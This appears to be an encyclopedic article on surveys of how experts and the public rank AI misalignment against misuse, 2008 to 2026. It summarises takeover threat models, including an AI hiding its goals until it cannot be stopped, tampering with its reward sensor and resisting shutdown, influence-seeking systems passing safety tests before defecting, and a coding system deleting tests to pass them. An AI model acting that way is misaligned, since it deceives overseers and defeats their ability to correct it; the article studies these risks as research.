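# How experts and the public have ranked AI misalignment against misuse, 2008 to 2026

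## What is being ranked, and how surveys rank it

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways, and the people who study the subject disagree about which is most likely. Some worry most about AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Others worry about people who use AI to do harm, or about a small group that uses it to take and keep power. Since 2008, researchers have tried to measure these worries with surveys, forecasting tournaments and opinion polls, and funders have shown their own ranking through their grants. The results are hard to compare because researchers have defined the categories differently from one study to the next and have used "risk" to mean different things.

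### The categories

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A minor example is a coding system that deletes a program's tests after a programmer tells it to make the program pass them. The catastrophic version is AI takeover, in which misaligned systems permanently take control from humans.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones an executive's voice to order a bank transfer. Concentration of power means that a person, company or government uses AI to gain control over others that is hard to reverse. For example, a ruler might use surveillance systems to identify the organisers of every protest before it starts. Because this is also deliberate, survey respondents may well count it as misuse if the questionnaire doesn't list it separately. Some researchers do list it separately, under labels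 such as "power centralization" or "human takeover".

Structural risk is harder to picture because the harm arises from competition or incentives, with no single accident or ill-intentioned user behind it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding this perspective to the two that analysts then relied on, misuse and accident. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state's leaders would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if they wanted only to defend themselves. Any war that followed need not involve AI weapons. They compare this with the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one much-debated reading, pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

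Their test is to imagine a change in one person's behaviour. A misuse risk shrinks if a malicious user loses access to the tool, and an accident risk shrinks if an engineer is more careful. Neither change would do much to reduce a structural risk.

An apparent accident can also have hidden structural causes. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. At the time, Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

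"Accident" in this scheme covers more than misalignment. A self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes may have exactly the goal its makers intended, so a survey about AI accidents doesn't specifically measure concern about misaligned AI. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so a poll about extinction alone leaves out an AI takeover that people survive, and most of what people fear from concentrated power.

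### Where the borders blur

Suppose an AI model supplies the design for a pathogen that kills a million people. If a terrorist asked for the design, the cause is misuse. If the model was pursuing its own goal and deceived a laboratory into making the pathogen, the cause is misalignment. If a vaccine team asked for a harmless strain and the model got it wrong, the cause is an accident. In any of these cases, there is also a structural cause if the developer skipped its safety tests to beat a rival to market.

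Survey designers have not found a way to keep risk categories from overlapping. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gave 272 experts one entry for weapons and cyberattacks and another for "dangerous capabilities", but acknowledges that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

Harm caused by carelessness is also hard to classify, because it falls between accident and misuse. In the discussion under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter took the post to mean that a substantial part of existential risk, maybe most of it, comes from harm that nobody intends but somebody negligently allows. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" does imply blame when a company deploys a product, since people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. Survey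 respondents also disagree about what the word covers, so two people with identical expectations can choose different answers.

### Four measures

Even with agreed categories, "Which risk is biggest?" has at least four meanings. Probability is the chance that the harm happens by some date, and severity is how bad it would be. Level of concern is how worried a respondent is, or thinks people ought to be. Marginal priority is where the next unit of money or effort should go, which may not be to the largest risk.

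The table shows invented numbers for one hypothetical respondent. She rates severity from 0 to 100, and her concern depends on probability multiplied by severity. She thinks an extra $10 million would cut the expected harm from misalignment by 2%, from misuse by 4%, and from concentration of power by only 0.5%, because few people know how to spend money to reduce it.

| Measure (all numbers invented) | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration of power | Her order |
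|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a catastrophe by 2050 | 3% | 10% | 6% | Misuse, power, misalignment |
| Severity if it happens | 100 | 10 | 60 | Misalignment, power, misuse |
| Concern (probability × severity) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | Power, misalignment, misuse |
| Harm prevented by an extra $10 million | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.018 | Misalignment, misuse, power |

She gives four different rankings from one consistent set of beliefs. A journalist who saw only the top row would report that she ranks misuse first, while one who saw only the third row would report that she worries about misuse least.

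Respondents probably don't multiply likelihood by severity when they rate their concern, which makes concern the hardest of the four to interpret. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, on a four-point scale from none to extreme (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They acknowledge that a scenario could score high because respondents thought it especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and that their data cannot separate these explanations.

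The same survey shows that researchers can consider a problem important without giving it priority for additional work. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is close to a definition of misalignment. Of the researchers who answered in 2023, 41% thought this a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Their importance ratings therefore don't show that they would fund it next.

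Ranking risks by severity requires comparing harms as different as deaths and dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues used five severity levels, and the top one, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a global democratic collapse. They note that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Weighting it that way would make concentration of power a much worse risk without changing anyone's forecast.

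The study's severity score also depends on probability, because the experts spread their probability over five severity levels and the researchers averaged the result. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (the study's closest category to a structural risk) tied at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, though the margins of error overlap.

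### Question formats

On a rating scale, respondents can score every risk high. Each of the eleven scenarios that Grace and colleagues listed drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from more than 30% of respondents. A forced choice, in which people must say which of several risks concerns them most, ranks the risks but doesn't show how far apart they are. Someone terrified of both misuse and misalignment can give the same answer as someone unconcerned about either. A pick list is a less restrictive form of forced choice. The polling company YouGov, for example, has asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a range of options.

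Open-text questions give respondents no list to choose from. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research institute, argues that this format captures the threats already on people's minds and stops respondents from selecting a risk they had never heard of. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, used it, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities had asked Americans for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, and the most common was about 1%. These results don't contradict the open-text figures, which are shares of respondents rather than probabilities, because someone who never otherwise thinks about AI ending humanity can still give it a 15% chance when a pollster asks.

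Conditional probability is the format that bears most directly on the causes of catastrophe. Respondents assume that a catastrophe has happened and estimate the chance that a given cause was responsible. This lets people who disagree wildly about the total risk compare how they divide it among causes. But the answer depends on how bad the catastrophe has to be. If the invented respondent's three catastrophes never overlap, and one of them has happened, the probability that misuse was responsible is 53% (10 out of 19). If she expects half of the misalignment catastrophes, one in six of the power grabs and one in a hundred of the misuse cases to be existential, then counting only existential catastrophes lowers the probability for misuse to 4% and raises it for misalignment from 16% to 58%.

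### Who answers

Researchers have mostly put these questions to four groups. Machine-learning researchers know the technology, but few have studied its consequences. Only 10.3% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. AI safety specialists have studied those consequences at length, but they entered the field because of the danger. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a sceptical essay, describes their community as an echo chamber in which a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment. The general public has no such stake and usually no settled view.

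Trained forecasters seem neutral. The best known are "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and specialists held discussions for four months, and neither group changed the other's views much.

However, a good forecasting record may not help here. The sceptical essay describes a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred falls below that floor, and the scoring penalty for those events is tiny. Detecting the fault with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared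 errors. Success with elections therefore cannot show whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a one-in-a-million risk. This is a strong objection to taking the probabilities literally, but a weaker one to comparing two AI risks, because the same floor could inflate both.

### Six orders of magnitude

A striking example of a framing effect came out of the same tournament. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question or the options on offer. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described the example to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team asked 912 members of the public, all college graduates, for the probability of various disasters by 2100. The median answer was 2% for human extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from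 any cause.

The team then surveyed the same people again, this time showing them about ten events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

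Karger's team had changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference in answers. The form probably matters somewhat. As a percentage, 1 in 30 million is 0.000003%, which hardly anyone would think to write. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting risks, reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to convey a slight risk might therefore give longer odds when the answer must be in the 1-in-X form.

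Respondents' answers clearly shift towards the examples they are shown. When the team cut the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that they may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to tell the researchers that the risk is very low. Answers given as percentages have the same problem at the high end. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

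The comparison between risks changed less. Under the percentage method, the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes (2 out of 5). Under the 1-in-X method, where the median for all causes was 1 in 15 million, it was 50%. This calculation is crude because a ratio of medians isn't the typical person's ratio, and people who pick the smallest number for everything make the risks look closer in size. Still, it gives some reason to trust rankings more than the probabilities behind them.

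By September 2024 nobody had run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers would change their answers less, given their quantitative training, and point out that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. But wording also affected their own respondents' answers. Collectively, they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to beat humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

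In one of the survey's wording experiments, Grace and colleagues asked one random group for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They asked another group for the probability that this happens through human inability to control advanced AI. The first question also covers misuse and every other route, so its answers should be higher, but 47% of the first group gave at least a 10% chance, against 51% of the second. A gap that small could be chance. Still, subtracting the second answer from the first to estimate these researchers' fear of misuse would give zero or a negative number.

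## 2008 to 2018: The first surveys and the first warnings about misuse

### Oxford, 2008

In July 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival, held a conference on global catastrophes. It drew scholars from many disciplines, as the University of Oxford's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008* records. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom handed round an informal questionnaire, asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published these medians:

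| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
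| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Superintelligent AI tied with molecular nanotech weapons (hypothetical arms made by machines that build things atom by atom) as the most likely cause of extinction, but AI ranked second to last as a cause of a million deaths. The participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Their median estimate for a billion deaths from AI was the same as for extinction, while for an engineered pandemic it fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 2% for extinction.

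Sandberg and Bostrom's survey had no separate item for people misusing AI. Its only AI item was "total killed by superintelligent AI", so a participant who feared a dictator in command of a superintelligence could have counted those deaths there, under wars, or nowhere. For nanotechnology, the survey did separate weapons from accidents, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction was ten times higher for weapons.

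Some participants had such fears. When invited to add risks to the list, several wrote in a totalitarian world government, and another suggestion was a high-tech attack on societies that depend on fragile computer systems. When asked for policy advice, some proposed crash programmes to ensure that AI and other new technologies ended up in the right hands. The survey gave no probability for any of these concerns.

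The numbers are weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered, and they left out blank responses, although some may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than their colleagues do. The survey also had no question about whether superintelligent AI would exist by 2100. A participant who answered 5% may have thought it was very unlikely to arrive by then but almost certainly lethal if it did, or likely to arrive but fairly safe.

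### One system with the wrong goals

Six years later, Bostrom gave the AI line in that table a detailed story. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about systems that vastly exceed human intelligence in virtually every area, and it argues that building one would probably end in catastrophe unless its makers took great care. The main steps are these:

1. An AI system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system can do most of that work itself, each improvement adds to the effort, and it may pass far beyond human level quickly.
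2. The first system to do this could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future alone. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, calls this the "first mover thesis".
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). A mind as able as Einstein's could want only to count blades of grass.
4. Whatever its final goal, such a system would have reasons to protect itself, to stop people changing its goal and to acquire resources (the "instrumental convergence thesis").
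5. A system with a badly specified goal would therefore have both the motive and the power to push humanity aside.

Bostrom (2014), in the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes how an AI could harm people without hating them. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this by giving helpful answers and making money. Once it is clever enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, and it may hide the idea until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of safety, because a system with the wrong goal would behave well too.

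Misuse has little place in this story. The sponsor paid for something harmless and the engineers tested it carefully, yet the ending would be much the same if terrorists had taken their place. Bostrom did consider who should benefit, and proposed that people develop superintelligence only for the good of all humanity. But a would-be dictator couldn't reliably make such a system serve him if nobody can reliably give it the goal they intend.

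The book reached people well outside philosophy. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Musk gave $10 million for research into keeping AI safe. In his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage judged it by far the best work on the subject but also set out three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of everyone else. Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly speeds its progress. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might limit both human and machine intelligence, noting that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

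These objections address the first two steps, speed and a single winner, but not whether an AI system might have the wrong goal. If Hanson is right, though, many systems of similar strength would exist at once, and their owners' intentions would matter much more than in Bostrom's story.

### Misuse beside accidents

A 2016 survey of AI researchers was the forerunner of the one that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. Most other evidence of how specialists weighed misuse in these years comes from essays and reports. One of the most consequential was by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that was about to make AI a major priority. He wrote about "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined roughly as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the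 agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

In a second essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky named misuse and accidents as the two dangers that could become global catastrophes. He argued that transformative AI might speed up the invention of some enormously powerful technology, which authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seekers could then misuse. He called the potential damage "nearly limitless" and thought it could be permanent. Some of the misuse he described is concentration of power.

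Karnofsky used "accidents" to mean something close to misalignment, along with failures to cope with changed circumstances. In one of his examples, a system trained to maximise a numerical reward might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, set it to the maximum and then resist being switched off. This would correctly solve the problem as its programmers had written it, and the behaviour might appear only after the system was deployed. Karnofsky also mentioned other risks, such as mass unemployment, but expected them to develop more gradually and do less extreme damage.

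He did not rank misuse against accidents, but his plans put accidents first, largely because there was more to do about them. He could list technical problems in preventing accidents that researchers could start on at once, while his team was still having initial conversations about which kinds of misuse to worry about. He also feared that paying people to discuss misuse would give them a reason to draw as much attention to it as possible, which could bring on premature regulation. He thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely overall, because he expected people to take precautions, but he also warned against letting misuse scenarios dominate thinking about AI. He wrote that attention could usefully shift back to misuse if research showed that accidents were easy to prevent.

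Karnofsky's evidence was a chain of reasoning he called highly debatable and private conversations with AI researchers. His team approached 35 and spoke to 25, about three-quarters of them senior researchers or tenure-track academics. Most seemed broadly supportive of his views, but most had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent researchers he suspected were highly sceptical declined to speak. He worried that his closest advisers might form an echo chamber. The conversations were a check on whether the field would dismiss the whole subject, and could not show whether misuse or accidents posed the greater danger.

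His colleague Daniel Dewey gave some sense of where the emphasis lay. The way powerful actors respond to advanced AI and choose to use it had historically received less attention among effective altruists, Dewey, in *Potential risks from advanced AI*, told them. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many early AI safety organisations had ties to them.)

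### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, was the first comprehensive treatment of misuse. Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book warmly, was the lead author, and his 25 coauthors came from universities, think tanks, security companies and the AI company OpenAI. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier, where specialists in AI safety met experts on drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) noted that AI safety research dealt with unintended harm, and they set out to study deliberate harm.

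Their central argument was that AI reduces the labour an attack takes. An attacker who wants to trick people into revealing passwords can send one crude email to a million addresses, or can study a single victim and write a convincing message. The second method works better but takes much more labour. If AI does the studying and writing, the attacker can send convincing messages to many victims. AI also lets less skilled people carry out attacks, and lets all attackers strike more often and at more targets. It could also make new attacks possible, such as imitating a voice or directing thousands of tiny drones, which people could not steer by hand.

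Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into those to digital, physical and political security. The political threats included mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video, and they thought these threats were most serious in authoritarian states. This worry was again partly about concentration of power, although they treated it as a kind of malicious use.

Brundage and colleagues drew on technical progress, expert discussion and invented scenarios. In about five years, the best image recognition systems had improved from roughly 70% accuracy to 98%, above the human benchmark of 95%. Computer-generated faces had gone from crude to nearly indistinguishable from photographs. These were good reasons to expect attackers would soon have better tools. They were weaker evidence of how much damage would follow, because defenders would have better tools too. The report left open which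 side would gain in the long run.

The report also can't show whether misuse is more dangerous than misalignment, because it covered only technologies that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were plausible within five years. That scope excluded superintelligence. The report also left out structural risks, which Brundage and colleagues called real, important and urgent. Several authors worked at institutions that had warned about accidents, including Bostrom's institute and Open Philanthropy. They were adding misuse to their concerns, and nothing in the report suggests that they had become less concerned about AI with the wrong goals.

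### The American public in June 2018

Four months later, between 6 and 14 June 2018, two researchers at the same Oxford institute surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). One of them, Allan Dafoe, also co-wrote the misuse report. Each respondent read descriptions of five "AI governance challenges" chosen at random from a list of 13, so about 770 people saw each one.

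For each challenge, respondents estimated the chance that it would affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. They chose from seven ranges, which Zhang and Dafoe converted to single figures (a "60–80% chance" became 70%). Respondents also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage the challenge carefully, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very). The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives the averages and a combined score, which is likelihood multiplied by importance.

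| Challenge | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world | Importance (0–3) | Combined score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 71% | 2.56 | 1.77 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 | 1.75 |
| Digital manipulation | 69% | 71% | 2.53 | 1.74 |
| Cyberattacks | 66% | 69% | 2.59 | 1.71 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 62% | 61% | 2.56 | 1.58 |
| Technological unemployment | 62% | 65% | 2.50 | 1.56 |
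| Value alignment | 60% | 64% | 2.55 | 1.54 |
| Disease diagnosis | 60% | 63% | 2.52 | 1.52 |
| US–China arms race | 60% | 63% | 2.52 | 1.52 |
| Hiring bias | 60% | 62% | 2.54 | 1.52 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 | 1.42 |
| Criminal justice bias | 56% | 58% | 2.53 | 1.41 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 58% | 2.47 | 1.36 |

Three of the top four are deliberate uses of AI against people, and the other, data privacy, is close to that. Value alignment ranked seventh for the United States and fifth for the world, and critical systems failure ranked last on both lists.

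The gap below the top four is clear, but the order in the middle means little because only 0.07 points separate fifth place from eleventh on the worldwide measure. Respondents rated every issue as important, with averages between 2.47 and 2.62, so differences in the combined score come mostly from likelihood. Ranked by importance alone, digital manipulation would fall from third to joint eighth, and autonomous weapons would rise from eleventh to third.

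The survey described the two challenges closest to misalignment very differently. Under "value alignment", respondents read that AI systems, while doing their jobs, could unintentionally go against their users' values, "such as physically harming people". Under "critical AI systems failure", they read that failures in military systems or infrastructure could kill at least 10% of humanity. Yet they rated critical AI systems failure as slightly less important. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that respondents had rated it lower because it seemed less likely. If so, the combined score counts likelihood twice, and the challenge with the most deaths was bound to score low.

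The likelihoods can't be literal forecasts either, because an average of 55% for a disaster on that scale affecting the United States within a decade is hard to believe. Zhang and Dafoe suggest in their longer report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that people may choose answers near the middle of whatever scale they see.

News coverage may have influenced the public's ranking. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were widely covering all of the top four challenges at the time. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had testified to Congress in April about the leak of user data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which announced in May that it was closing. But nobody had asked the public about the same 13 challenges before the scandal, so there is no earlier ranking to compare. Facebook was already unusually distrusted in a pilot survey that Zhang and Dafoe ran in July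 2017, which is some evidence that the news did not create the public's worry by itself.

### Comparing the public with the specialists

By 2018, specialists were concerned about misuse as well as runaway AI. Surveillance, manipulation and cyberattacks, which the public ranked near the top, were also central to the misuse report. The public appeared to care most about misuse, but specialists had written the list of risks people chose from, and it did not include a superintelligent system taking over.

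Zhang and Dafoe began their survey by asking about 15 global risks, from water shortages to terrorism. "Harmful consequences" of AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest likelihood, at 45%, and had the second-lowest expected impact. Zhang and Dafoe saw a tension between this result and Sandberg and Bostrom's from the 2008 conference, and suggested that the public might need more education about AI risk. They also suggested that people might expect the worst harm to come later than the ten years in the question. Elsewhere in the survey, 12% of respondents said that machines able to outperform a typical person at almost every economically relevant task would be "extremely bad", possibly causing human extinction.

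The second explanation is at least as plausible, because the two surveys differed in almost every respect. The 2008 participants looked ahead 92 years and estimated the chance of specific death tolls. The Americans looked ahead ten years and considered a "significant negative impact" on a tenth of the world's population. The AI item, as worded in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, covered "intended or unintended consequences", so it combined misuse with misalignment. Someone answering both surveys could, without contradiction, have given superintelligent AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100 and AI surveillance a 69% chance of affecting many Americans by 2028.

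Survey results also depend heavily on who responds. In the 2018 survey, ratings generally differed more between groups of people than between challenges. On average, 85% of Americans older than 73 called each challenge very important, compared with 40% of those younger than 38. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated all 13 challenges as less important than other people did. A later survey that recruited more engineers could therefore find less concern about each risk even if nobody had changed their mind.

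## 2019 to 2022: AI safety researchers disagree about the likeliest catastrophe

Earlier surveys had asked specialists how likely an AI catastrophe was, but not what would cause it. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about causes in a survey sent to 135 people who worked on AI safety or AI governance, at organisations including the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI. Seventy-five (56%) replied.

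The survey described five scenarios and included "other scenarios" as a sixth option. It asked respondents to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that each option was responsible. The definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

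### The five scenarios

The "Superintelligence" scenario was Bostrom's story of a single system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more scenarios came from *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that things would probably not go wrong in the way Bostrom described unless AI improved very fast. He expected companies and governments to be using AI widely by the time things went wrong, and he set his two-part story in that world.

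Part I of *What failure looks like* argues that machine learning will help people much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are not. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and counting which ones work, but it can't learn by trial and error to help him decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the result. In the scenario it describes, police forces use machine learning to reduce complaints, and end up suppressing the complaints and hiding their failures. Investors get richer on paper while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world.

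In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people notice these problems for a while and choose better measures. Eventually the world becomes too complicated for them to do this without AI, and the AI that helps them is also pursuing something measurable. Any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

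Part II is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers train a system by keeping whatever changes make it score well on a task. A system that seeks influence for its own ends will score well, because pleasing its developers is a good way to gain more influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worried that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured that training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have it.

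If influence-seeking systems appeared, they would learn to pass any test that rewarded them for seeming harmless. They would do useful work until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack left people too weak to recover from a widespread failure. Some systems would then stop cooperating, the disruption would lead others to do the same, and humans would lose control permanently. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", but humans could also lose control quietly, for example if military leaders gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

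In both parts, AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, so a researcher who switched from Bostrom's scenario to either of Christiano's would still worry most about misalignment. Part I is also partly a structural risk, because anyone who slows down falls behind competitors.

The last two scenarios began with human actions. In "war", developments in AI turn a human conflict into an existential catastrophe. For example, a country that gained a military lead through AI might press its advantage, or its rivals, expecting this, might attack first. "Misuse" covered any other deliberate use of AI that ended in existential catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the unpublished full results in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. His examples of misuse were terrorists who get superweapons from AI, a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever, and billionaires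 who become a permanent oligarchy. The last two are examples of concentration of power, which the survey did not list as a separate scenario.

### A five-way tie

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Some respondents described these other scenarios in comments, and most of their ideas had never appeared in print.

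Respondents disagreed despite the tie. Of them, 64% gave a probability of 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and answers differed from the mean by an average of 13 percentage points. That average would have been about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option.

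Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die), although they had been told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Alexander had expected war and misuse to rank higher, because people could do terrible things with AI long before anyone built a superintelligence. He also noticed that people in policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, and technical researchers about misalignment. The graphs were hard to read, but he estimated the difference as around 10% versus 15%. If so, inviting more policy specialists would have changed the ranking a little.

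### Why the medians do not add up

Three of the five scenarios were forms of misalignment. Their medians add up to somewhere between 30% and 37.5%. Yet when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett took each respondent's total for the three, the median total was 50%. Three invented researchers show how both results can be correct:

| Researcher (all numbers invented) | Superintelligence | Whimper | Bang | Total for misalignment |
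|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |

All three researchers give misalignment 50%, but each considers a different scenario likeliest. The median is the middle answer in a column, so the single 30% in each column has no effect on it, and the three medians add up to only 30%. The means include the high answers and add up to 50%. The real answers follow the same pattern. The mean for each of the five scenarios was between 15% and 18%, so the means for the three misalignment scenarios add up to between 45% and 54%.

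These specialists gave misalignment about half of the total probability and misuse about a sixth, although the medians alone suggest that they feared the two equally. The mean for "other" scenarios was 25%, so even if all of them were types of misuse, misuse would average no more than 43%. Deliberate human action could overtake misalignment only if war were added as well, which would bring the total to between 55% and 61%.

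However, the list of options may have created much of this lead. A respondent with no opinion who divided the probability evenly among the six options would give each 16.7%, and the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total, very close to the survey's averages. Individual answers were far from even, but unsure people tend to give some probability to everything on a list, and these respondents were very unsure. A survey with one entry for misalignment and separate entries for terrorism, dictatorship and corporate power might have put deliberate harm first.

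The field still has no consolidated overview of the catastrophe scenarios that researchers have proposed, so the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute are reviewing them in *Solving the Right Problem*.

### Lower estimates for the "Superintelligence" scenario

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. They reported this from memory, and nobody had recorded their earlier estimates. Some decline was likely anyway, since people who joined the field because Bostrom's argument alarmed them would have started with high estimates, which had more room to fall than to rise.

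The change followed a great deal of new argument about AI risk, not an AI incident. By August 2020, critics had attacked Bostrom's assumption that one system would suddenly pull ahead of all the others. Almost all the rival scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, in work such as Karnofsky's 2016 discussion of misuse, Allan Dafoe's 2018 work on war and Christiano's 2019 essay. Ben Garfinkel, Richard Ngo and Tom Adamczewski had written about how the case for worrying about AI was shifting. No AI system had yet tried to take over the world, and none was capable enough for its good behaviour to be reassuring.

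A new scenario can lower the estimate for an old one even if nobody finds the old one less convincing. Conditional probabilities must add up to 100%, so any probability a researcher gives to a new scenario has to come from the others. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett similarly suggested that respondents may have come to expect a different catastrophe to happen first, without thinking a sudden leap in machine intelligence any less plausible.

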